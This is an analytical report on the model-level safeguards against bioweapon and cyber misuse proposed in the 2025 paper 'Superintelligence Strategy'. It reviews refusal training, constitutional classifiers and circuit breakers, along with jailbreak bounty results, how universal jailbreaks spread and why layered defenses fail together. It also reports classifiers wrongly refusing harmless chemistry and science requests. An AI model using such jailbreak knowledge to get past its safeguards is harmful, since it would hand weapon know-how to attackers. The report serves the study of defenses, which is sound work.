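# Model-level safeguards against bioweapon and cyber misuse in "Superintelligence Strategy"

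## What the paper proposes and how much of it is compulsory

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper that treats advanced AI as a national security problem. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and advises xAI and Scale AI. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI when the paper came out. The three define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and their plan to prepare for it has three pillars. Under deterrence, rival states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for superintelligence, a standoff named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness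 covers chip manufacturing, military use of AI, legal rules for AI agents and political stability at home.

Much of the debate since *Superintelligence Strategy* was published has been about sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, defends the deterrence pillar throughout and does not discuss safeguards on AI models. Those safeguards are part of nonproliferation, and they are needed because threats are unlikely to deter terrorists. A rival can threaten a state's data centers, its cities and the survival of its government, but a terrorist cell has little that anyone can hold at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose limiting what terrorists are able to do, as governments already do by controlling fissile material and the precursors of chemical weapons.

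"Superintelligence Strategy" names three levers. Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from getting them to rogue actors. Information security means protecting a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, from theft. AI security is the paper's term for measures on the AI system itself, some to keep people from misusing it and some to keep it from escaping control. This report covers only the measures against misuse.

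AI security depends heavily on information security. A filter works only while the developer runs the model. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model without the filter and retrain it until it stops refusing. Hendrycks and colleagues want the weights to be safe from terrorists and disloyal insiders. They consider it daunting, and less crucial, to also protect the weights from the best foreign intelligence services.

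### The two threats

The paper's reference case for bioterrorism is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult was a small group with no state backing that wanted to kill at random and got as far as making a chemical weapon. "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that an AI system with expert knowledge could give the next such group the skill Aum Shinrikyo lacked, and could let one determined person do work that now takes a trained team.

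One can also read this history the other way. Aum had money, chemists, its own laboratories and several years to prepare, yet it killed about as many people as some lone gunmen have. Its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. If it failed because of equipment, organization or luck, better advice would have changed little. The comparison supports the paper's argument only if Aum failed for lack of know-how that an AI model can pass on through chat.

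The Virology Capabilities Test tries to measure this kind of practical knowledge. Its questions, often with a photograph, describe a problem in a virology laboratory, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong. This knowledge rarely appears in textbooks. People learn it by working in a laboratory, so biosecurity specialists long considered it a barrier that novices could not overcome by reading. In results published in April 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, then the best model on the test, scored about 44 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts.

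Hendrycks described a similar project in *Community Perspective*, an interview for the AI2050 research fellowship program. Virology doctoral students from Harvard and MIT photographed their benches and petri dishes, told an AI model what they were trying to do, and asked it what to do next. Hendrycks argued that if models can provide such skills, the risk grows by several orders of magnitude, because the skills would spread from a few hundred people with virology doctorates to anyone who can jailbreak a model, meaning get around its safeguards through prompting.

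The test results are strong evidence for one step in that chain, that a model can give better advice than most specialists on the problems it was asked about. They don't show that a novice who follows the advice ends up with a working virus, and the jump from a few hundred people to "anybody" leaves out materials, equipment and intent. However, the scores date from the spring of 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so o3's 44 percent is better read as a lower bound for current systems.

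The second threat is cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which the paper illustrates more with scenarios than with measurements. In one scenario, an attacker takes over large numbers of digital thermostats and switches them on and off every few minutes, causing surges in the power grid that burn out transformers, which take years to replace. In another, false sensor readings at a water treatment plant let contaminated water reach the public. Well-resourced states could already attempt such attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that capable AI hackers will make them possible for people who aren't deterred by the threat of retaliation.

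Safeguards against bioweapon and cyber misuse have to work differently. Few people outside a few laboratories have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. But a request to find a flaw in a pump controller's software reads the same whether it comes from the utility's engineer or from an attacker who wants to shut the pump down. The model's developer can't block the attacker without also blocking the engineer unless it knows who is asking.

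### The safeguards

"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from industries that already handle dangerous things. Chemical plants must meet safety requirements because an accident there harms people who never dealt with the company. Firms that make DNA to order screen orders and refuse those for known pathogens. Nuclear operators are legally liable for accidents. DNA screening is the closest model for how the paper proposes that AI companies handle requests, and nuclear liability is the model for what should happen if they do it badly.

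Developers build model-level safeguards into a model or place them directly around it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. An input filter scans the user's request, an output filter scans the model's answer, and either can block the exchange. Neither filter depends on the model refusing, so both still apply when a user has persuaded the model to answer a dangerous request.

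A circuit breaker is trained into the model and halts it when internal activity corresponding to harmful content appears, whatever wording prompted it. Hendrycks, who helped develop the technique, told AI2050 that developers usually harden a model by training it to withstand a large collection of known jailbreaks, but attackers can always write new ones. An attacker may also disguise a request, but a model that is going to give useful help with a weapon presumably has to represent the weapon somewhere in its processing, and the circuit breaker acts on that representation.

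Hendrycks and colleagues write that developers can use such methods to make models "significantly resistant to manipulation". They list training AI systems to refuse harmful requests among the "tame" technical subproblems of AI strategy, meaning those with a clear goal that engineers can work toward. They contrast these with "wicked" problems such as terrorism as a whole, which keep changing and have no final solution. Their optimism is therefore about an engineering task, and only results against real attackers can confirm it.

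Know-your-customer checks are meant to distinguish the engineer from the attacker when both type the same words. Before giving access to a capability, the company verifies who the user is and why they need it. The name comes from banking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, explains that governments require banks to vet customers to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism. A bank may ask for government-issued identification, check lists of known or suspected terrorists for the customer's name, and review past transactions by hand. An AI developer would first have to decide which uses justify access to a risky capability, and then collect evidence that a given user has such a use. It might also have to prohibit VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from and would make location checks unreliable.

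The American screening framework for gene synthesis is a precedent for biology. It recommends, but does not require, that companies check orders against databases of known pathogens and verify that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. Applying the same customer check to AI would let a vaccine researcher use a model's full knowledge of virology, while the public got a version that declines to help with the dangerous parts. This partly answers the complaint that safeguards hinder useful science, though scientists would have to do paperwork.

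The next step is safeguard stress testing, in which government officials or their contractors try to get a model with its safeguards switched on to help them build or use a weapon. This measures what an ill-intentioned user can get out of the model rather than what the model knows, which is what a test like the virology one measures. A model could therefore know a great deal of virology and still do well in stress testing. Hendrycks and colleagues would make this testing mandatory.

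Finally, "Superintelligence Strategy" favors liability over licensing. Under a licensing system, a developer would need an agency's approval before releasing a model. Presumptive liability requires no such approval, but if someone uses the model to do grave harm, the law presumes that the developer is partly responsible unless the developer shows otherwise. This gives developers a reason to build good safeguards in advance and leaves them free to choose which ones.

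### What "mandatory" covers

"Superintelligence Strategy" would require developers to let the government try to break their safeguards, but not to install a filter, train in a circuit breaker or reach a set rate of refusals. The paper says its approach to liability clarifies incentives "rather than mandating specific safeguards", and a figure in the expert version, the longer of the paper's two editions, classes the arrangement as light-touch legislation. The executive summary is milder. It says AI companies "can be incentivized" to adopt measures that detect and prevent malicious use, and it does not mention compulsory tests.

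The distinction would matter most when a model did badly in testing. If government testers found that a new model, with every safeguard on, would still coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus, a licensing agency could keep it off the market. Under a liability rule alone, the developer could still release it, knowing that a court might one day read the government's report on the weakness. That risk could deter a cautious company almost as strongly as a ban, but it might do very little to deter one that was reckless or close to bankruptcy.

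The accounts written for a general audience don't call for more either. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which Hendrycks and Schmidt published in Time the same week as the paper, limits nonproliferation to hardware. It calls for stronger export controls on AI chips, records of chip movements as tight as those for uranium, and federal agencies with the authority to shut down illicit distribution routes. It doesn't mention safeguards on models. The summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sounds firmer because it says developers "should implement" technical measures against misuse, but it doesn't say who would make them do it.

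Hendrycks's wording to AI2050 differs oddly from the paper's. He favored requiring AI companies to keep their voluntary safety commitments, but in the same answer he called for basic regulations "incentivizing" companies to test their models for weaponization risks or put safeguards in place, so even testing would be a matter of incentives. The mandatory stress test in the expert version is thus the strongest form of the demand, and someone who had read only the executive summary or the Time article would not know about it.

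"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes stricter government oversight for chips than for model-level safeguards, including round-the-clock monitoring of data centers with tamper-evident cameras, physical inspections, detailed ownership records, and larger penalties for breaking export controls. Part of the reason is probably that chips are easier to check, since an inspector can count them and see whether any have gone missing. Safeguard methods change from year to year, and a statute that required circuit breakers in 2025 might have tied every developer to a method that researchers later learned to defeat. Testing the result and leaving the method open avoids that problem, but it also leaves the public with no guaranteed minimum of protection.

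### Why imperfect layers might be enough

Light obligations make more sense given that "Superintelligence Strategy" expects safeguards to fall well short of perfect, and argues that several imperfect layers together lower the overall risk. Someone who wants an AI system's help with a pathogen would have to get past the identity check, the model's training to refuse, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the circuit breaker. They would then still need materials, and might run into a DNA company that screens its orders. AI gives the most help to people with little skill of their own, who are also the most likely to get stuck at an early layer, so a safeguard that a gifted hacker can beat in a week may still stop most of the people the paper is concerned with.

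The paper's other argument is that nonproliferation is worthwhile even if it keeps a capability out of dangerous hands for only some years. Society can use those years to become more resilient, so that the capability does less damage once it spreads. For instance, a water utility can replace old control software, and a health service can get quicker at spotting outbreaks. The argument has force only if somebody does this work while the safeguards last, and AI security does not itself make anyone do it.

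To answer these two arguments, a critic would have to show that the same attack tends to get through all the safeguards at once, or that the delay they cause is too short to be useful. Showing that one safeguard fails is not enough, because "Superintelligence Strategy" assumes that each of them will sometimes fail.

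## Whether the safeguards withstand determined attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues head their passage on the safeguards "Model-Level Safeguards Can Be Fairly Robust". In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the paper, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied, "In practice I am not yet convinced." The paper also includes a table that lists refusal training as a "tame" technical problem. Mowshowitz thinks the tame problems are probably solvable, but points out that no existing system resists jailbreaks without losing much of its everyday usefulness.

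The two positions are closer than they sound, because a safeguard that takes a skilled attacker many hours to break is fairly robust even though it can be broken. They disagree over how much work a jailbreak takes and how many harmless requests a developer has to refuse to make it that hard, both of which testers can measure.

The word "tame" may not fully describe robustness, because attackers study every new defense and look for a way around it. That puts robustness at least partly among the paper's "wicked" problems. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede in their FAQ that resistance to sophisticated attacks doesn't improve by itself as models become more capable.

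### How the three safeguards work

For refusal training, a developer collects dangerous requests, pairs them with good and bad answers, often rated by people, and adjusts the model's parameters until it favors the good answers. The model keeps its dangerous knowledge and only learns from these examples when to decline, so it may fail to decline a request that differs enough from them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested two small models trained this way. Without any jailbreak, one model complied with 12 percent of harmful requests and the other with 58 percent. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, still treated the robustness of such training as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025).

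The filters that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are classifiers, separate language models that only score text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is allowed (explaining high-school chemistry, say) and what is not (purifying restricted chemicals). A model without refusal training then writes thousands of sample questions and answers of both kinds. Software produces more examples by translating these, rewording them and inserting them into known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses all of these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. As the protected model writes each word of an answer, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the score passes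 a threshold.

When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new training data for the classifier. But a classifier that scores only one side of a conversation can miss an exchange that is harmful only when the question and answer are taken together. Lowering the classifier's threshold blocks more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework.

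Circuit breakers work inside the model. Zou and colleagues train with two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversation that the model should go on handling as before. Each text produces long lists of numbers at the model's inner layers, which are its internal representation of that text. If *r* is the representation in the original model and *r′* the one in the model under training, the training minimizes

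c₁ · max(0, cos(*r*, *r′*)) + c₂ · ‖*r* − *r′*‖

with the first term computed on the harmful texts and the second on the harmless ones. The cosine is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's handling of harmful material away from the path that used to end in a harmful answer, while the second keeps everything else where it was. The weights begin with all the emphasis on the first term and end evenly split. Afterwards, a model that starts on a harmful answer tends to drift into a refusal or into nonsense.

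Hendrycks and colleagues describe circuit breakers as acting when they detect weapon-related processing, but the main version, which retrains the model, contains no detector. Zou and colleagues also tested a version with one, a small "probe" that reads the model's internal activity and stops the answer if it detects harm. It did somewhat worse than the retraining, though probes have since become more important. Both versions depend on their training examples. Protection was strong for the kinds of harm in the training set and weaker for less similar kinds, and the study covered only single questions, not long conversations.

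### The evidence the paper cites

"Superintelligence Strategy" offers thin support for the claim that most needs it, that safeguards withstand determined attackers. It has one citation for filters, one for circuit breakers, and one for its only number, that some AI systems have resisted "tens of thousands of attempted circumventions before any success". The number comes from an October 2024 Forbes article by Sarah Emerson about a team of hackers who test models for companies such as OpenAI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't name the systems, say who attacked them or explain what counted as a success. The paper's FAQ gives the figure as "thousands" and credits input and output filters alone, while the main text credits all the methods combined.

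The other two sources are proper experiments, though by now they are history, since the models they protected are several generations old.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers worked an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model, although nine answered more than six. At full detail, the best tester managed six questions across all their reports.

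The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and ran automated attacks on it with questions about chemical weapons. It blocked 95 percent of the jailbreak attempts, while refusal training alone blocked 14 percent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7 percent more computing. The human testers had not attacked this version, so the strong result against people and the modest increases in refusals and computing came from different systems. Mowshowitz's complaint about usefulness was a fair reading of the study when Hendrycks and colleagues cited it in March 2025.

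Hendrycks co-wrote the circuit breaker study, published in June 2024, so it isn't independent support. Zou and colleagues tested each model under nine kinds of attack and once with no attack. On average, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on a version of Meta's Llama 3, and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on a model from the French company Mistral. The circuit breakers added no running cost and lowered general ability scores by less than 1 percent. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama, and refusing one harmless request in sixteen would annoy many customers. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argued that the robustness claims might be too high and reported a 100 percent attack success rate in one class of test, although that test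 assumes access that users of a hosted model don't have.

### Results since then

Anthropic's next system is the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had testers attack the older design again and then three successors, using eight questions about the same four kinds of weapon. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

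| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, question and answer scored separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, costly one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

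The older design failed about once in 53,000 attempts, so the "tens of thousands" in Forbes was roughly right for systems of this kind, whatever its basis. But an attempt takes seconds, so tens of thousands of attempts can amount to a few days of one person's work. Four of the 13 jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions, and the testers who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average.

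Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and it did not work on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this their most robust system, and it may be, but one success is very little evidence. If the production version had been exactly as weak as the older design, a run of 198,000 attempts would still have produced one jailbreak or none about 12 percent of the time. Bounty testing can also miss jailbreaks. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the third row, but experts outside the bounty program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

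The gains in efficiency and usefulness are much better established. The production version refuses one request in 2,000 and needs a small fraction of the computation the older design did. Mowshowitz's second reply no longer holds up well on this point, at least for weapons of mass destruction. However, the average refusal rate hides which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for requests overall, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

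All these numbers come from the company that sells the product. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reported that experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. That is fast progress, but an expert could still find a jailbreak in about a working day.

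Developers now use more kinds of safeguard than "Superintelligence Strategy" lists. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the research organization GovAI, sorts current practice into five interventions: filtering the training data, post-training techniques (including refusal training), monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. "Superintelligence Strategy" leaves out data filtering, which removes the most dangerous material so that the model isn't trained on it. A jailbreak can't extract what a model doesn't know, although a capable model may work some of it out.

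### Biology and cyber are different cases

The classifier results cover biological, chemical, and nuclear or radiological weapons but not hacking, and they may not apply to it. AISI found that protection varies substantially between developers and between types of misuse, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK.

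Cyber misuse is probably harder to prevent than bioweapon misuse, for two reasons. First, a classifier's only input is the text of the exchange, and a utility's engineer and an attacker can type the same text. Any threshold strict enough to stop attackers will also stop many engineers, which is why developers turn to verified access for professionals. Second, unreliable help is more useful to someone writing an attack program, who can run it and see whether it works, than to a novice in a biology laboratory, who can't tell good advice from bad. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks partly because such a novice needs an AI that is reliable at every step.

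The safeguards also have to restrain much more capable models than they did when "Superintelligence Strategy" came out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't measure how well those safeguards work, but they do show what an attacker who got past them would gain.

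### Why layers may fail together

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their case for several safeguards with the Swiss cheese model, which is standard in accident research. Each safeguard is like a slice with holes, but the holes are in different places, so little gets through the whole stack.

How much protection extra layers of safeguards add depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are three layers and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of attacks get past all three. If all three fail on the same attacks, 10 percent get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Even a small overlap makes a large difference. If each layer still misses 10 percent, but 1 percent of attacks beat every layer for some shared reason and the other failures are unrelated, about 1.1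 percent get through. That is about eleven times the share that would get through if all the failures were unrelated.

Real safeguard layers probably share some weaknesses. In the January 2025 prototype, for example, Anthropic had made both the classifiers and the model they guarded from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed on a sample of their testers' questions. Without safeguards, 16 percent of the attacks succeeded, and refusal training lowered that only to 14 percent. An input classifier brought this down to 2 percent and an output classifier to 0.5 percent. The combined safeguards worked, but refusal training contributed little against these determined attackers.

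Cunningham and colleagues examined this overlap and found that two separate classifiers tended to make mistakes on the same exchanges. A classifier and a probe agreed less often, and combining them cut successful attacks by more than combining two classifiers did. This is good evidence for a narrower form of the Swiss cheese argument, in which layers help when they work from different information and a third filter of the same kind may add very little. It also gives some support to the idea behind circuit breakers, since the probe also uses the model's internal activity.

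### Repeated attempts and reusable jailbreaks

Attackers can also try again. Suppose, again for illustration, that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Over 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. The *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, an expert assessment written for governments, says in its second update that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. That would correspond to about 7 percent per try if the tries were independent. Those tests appear to have concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so the rate doesn't transfer to someone asking for help with a weapon, though repeated tries raise the chance of success there too.

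Using an average success rate also assumes that every attacker starts from nothing. That isn't true with a universal jailbreak, because one expert can spend 30 hours finding it and then give it to a thousand people who could never have found it themselves. This is a serious problem for the paper's argument that layers stop the least skilled, since an unskilled person with the expert's jailbreak gets as far as the expert did. A universal jailbreak also improves the odds of finishing a long project. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker without one has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a project is then 0.6 percent, compared with close to 100 percent for an attacker whose jailbreak works on every question.

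The best reply is that attackers can't make 10,000 attempts without consequences. The paid testers could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them, and Anthropic told them which of their answers had counted. A real attacker gets no such feedback and leaves a trail of blocked requests. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to monitor users' behavior and cut off those who try to jailbreak a model, with identity checks to make it hard to return under another name. If a company closed an account after 20 blocked attempts, each account in the example above would have a 0.2 percent chance of success, and making all 10,000 attempts would take 500 identities. In an appendix on metrics, the paper proposes measuring both the number of attempts before a jailbreak and how long a company takes to notice a tester abusing its system. Detection time is probably the better guide to real risk.

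Bans work less well against someone who arrives with a working jailbreak, because there are no failed attempts for the developer to notice. The developer has to detect the jailbreak in use, with a check that doesn't share the filter's weakness, and then retrain the filter. The more widely people share a jailbreak, the sooner the developer is likely to find it, so a small group that keeps one to itself is harder to deal with.

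There is some evidence that monitoring catches attempted misuse. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, discusses Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which described several cases in which researchers had tried to use its models for biological work with possible harmful uses. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity in every case it described and strengthened its defenses afterwards. Stiefel finds this encouraging, and the cases do show that the company monitors use. But a company can only report the misuse it has noticed, so the cases can't show what share it catches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more generally that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their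 safeguards and monitoring.

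## Whether restricting access is the right aim

A safeguard that nobody could break would still do harm if it mostly kept out defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore need a separate argument for restricting access. That argument concerns whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same technology (the offense-defense balance).

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that attackers gain more than defenders in biology. Developing a cure for an engineered virus takes far longer than releasing the virus, which keeps multiplying in the meantime, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Critical infrastructure suffers from "patch lag", meaning that operators can take years or decades to repair flaws in their software. A power plant may be unable to stop for an update, the company that wrote the software may have closed, or the new version may not work with old equipment.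 Operators have to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that giving everyone an expert AI virologist or hacker would help attackers more than defenders. Its general rule is that a dual-use technology, meaning one with both peaceful and harmful uses, should spread freely if it favors defense, but not if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe.

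"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that biology favors attackers, but it compares an attack with the slowest defense, developing a cure. Masks, disease monitoring and the screening of DNA orders can all be used before a cure exists. But giving the general public expert advice on virology would do little to improve these defenses, and the specialists who need that advice are few enough to vet. The case for restricting access in biology therefore holds even if defense is stronger than the paper assumes.

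The argument for restricting access is less clear-cut in cyber. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. But the same AI model can look for flaws in a browser and in a water utility's pump controller, so restricting the model to protect the pump also slows the people who fix the browser.

### Open-weight models and the proposed red line

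The effectiveness of safeguards on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, also depends on what other developers release. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, as easily as from a stolen one, and its developer can't recall it once thousands of people have copied it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want an international "red line" against releasing the weights of models above certain levels of capability, such as that of an expert virologist. They think releasing such weights publicly may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make bioweapons.

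"Superintelligence Strategy" models the agreement on the Biological Weapons Convention, which is an odd choice. That treaty has no inspectorate, and the paper's comparison of policies lists it under "low control". The paper recommends the medium level, and its examples of that level are the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical facilities. The passage on the red line doesn't specify who would test a model before release, or what would happen to a country whose companies ignored the rule.

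It may also be too late to draw the red line at the level the paper names. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, the best of them have probably passed o3's score by now, unless their developers kept virology out of the training data. Governments would then have to draw the line at some higher level, such as the ability to coach a novice through an entire project.

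They would also need China's agreement. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies build products on them, so a purely American ban on releases would leave those models available while removing their American competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might cooperate out of self-preservation, as it and the Soviet Union did with the United States on weapons of mass destruction.

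A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters for its own customers, but people who download the model don't get those filters. Filtering the training data affects downloaded copies too, although someone with the right texts and enough computing power could still teach the model some of what was left out.

Once people can download a model that gives the same help as a hosted one, blocking that help on the hosted model only inconveniences attackers. Safeguards on hosted models can therefore effectively restrict access only to capabilities that the best open-weight models lack, and only for as long as that difference lasts.

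### The case for resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy Response* (April 2025), a reply to the paper, argues that nobody can contain a digital good that many people want, and that biodefense deserves more of the effort. The first point is a good objection to the comparison with uranium, which is hard to produce and can't be copied. It is a weaker objection to safeguards on a hosted model, because users never receive the weights.

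In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner treats "Superintelligence Strategy" as an unusually clear statement of a view that many people in AI safety hold. Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind that view, namely that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready to stop them. Toner rejects only the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the one way to cope.

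The objection is that controls meant to prevent misuse would become more invasive and less effective each year. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But preventing misuse means controlling a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate, inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

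Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help infrastructure operators rework their security, plan for recovery from a major cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these ideas as a non-specialist's sketch. Better forecasts would let preparation start earlier, and limited restrictions, such as holding back open releases for a year or two, would leave more time for it.

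Toner overstates her disagreement with "Superintelligence Strategy". She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use". They say it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, two of the measures Toner lists. They do put less emphasis on such measures than Toner does. Their chapter on nonproliferation describes chip tracking, information security and safeguards in detail but has two sentences on resilience.

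The remaining disagreement is largely about how much time restricting access can gain. Toner's couple of years and Kapoor and Narayanan's few months measure different things, since a model can be free to download long before it runs on a laptop. The shorter figure is more relevant because an attacker can rent a server. A few months may be enough to patch a browser, but not to replace a utility's control software or develop a vaccine. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the gap is short because nobody enforces a red line, and that an agreement would lengthen it. An agreement might work while only a handful of developers can reach the dangerous level of capability, but it becomes harder as costs fall and more developers have to comply.

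Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough either, and is pessimistic about how society would fare if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

### The cost of extraordinary measures

Kapoor and Narayanan address the wider approach rather than this paper. In their essay, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

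By this standard the paper's safeguards are a mixed case. They are precautionary and burden developers rather than terrorists, but ordinary legislation could establish both mandatory testing and liability. Kapoor and Narayanan place a proposal for voluntary testing before release low on their scale, and say such testing could give defenders more time. They object far more to the restrictions they expect to follow as capabilities spread, when a government committed to nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the publication of research.

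The history of ordinary software also supports the case against restricting access. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption and proposed backdoors so that it could read private messages. It later gave up those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Free automated tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have benefited because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. These examples don't resolve the concern about patch lag, however, since they mostly involve software that somebody maintains. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are under-defended and at real risk.

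Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience is neglected because it takes funding, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at, while restricting a company can take a single executive decision. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect policymakers to become more ready to act as AI becomes more prominent and the economy grows with it. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, governments may not use the time gained by restriction to build resilience, and the damage will be greater when the restriction fails.

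A US order in June 2026 came close to the kind of action they warn about. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government barred all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

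Three days later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that security specialists wanted the order reversed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were back by July 1, with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases. "Superintelligence Strategy" does not call for such an order. But the episode shows that an imperfect safeguard, which the paper regards as normal, can prompt a government to shut off access altogether, depriving defenders of their tools.

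### Telling defenders from attackers

Restriction is hardest to justify in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need the same help, such as proof that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI acknowledged this overlap in a December 2025 statement quoted in Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025).

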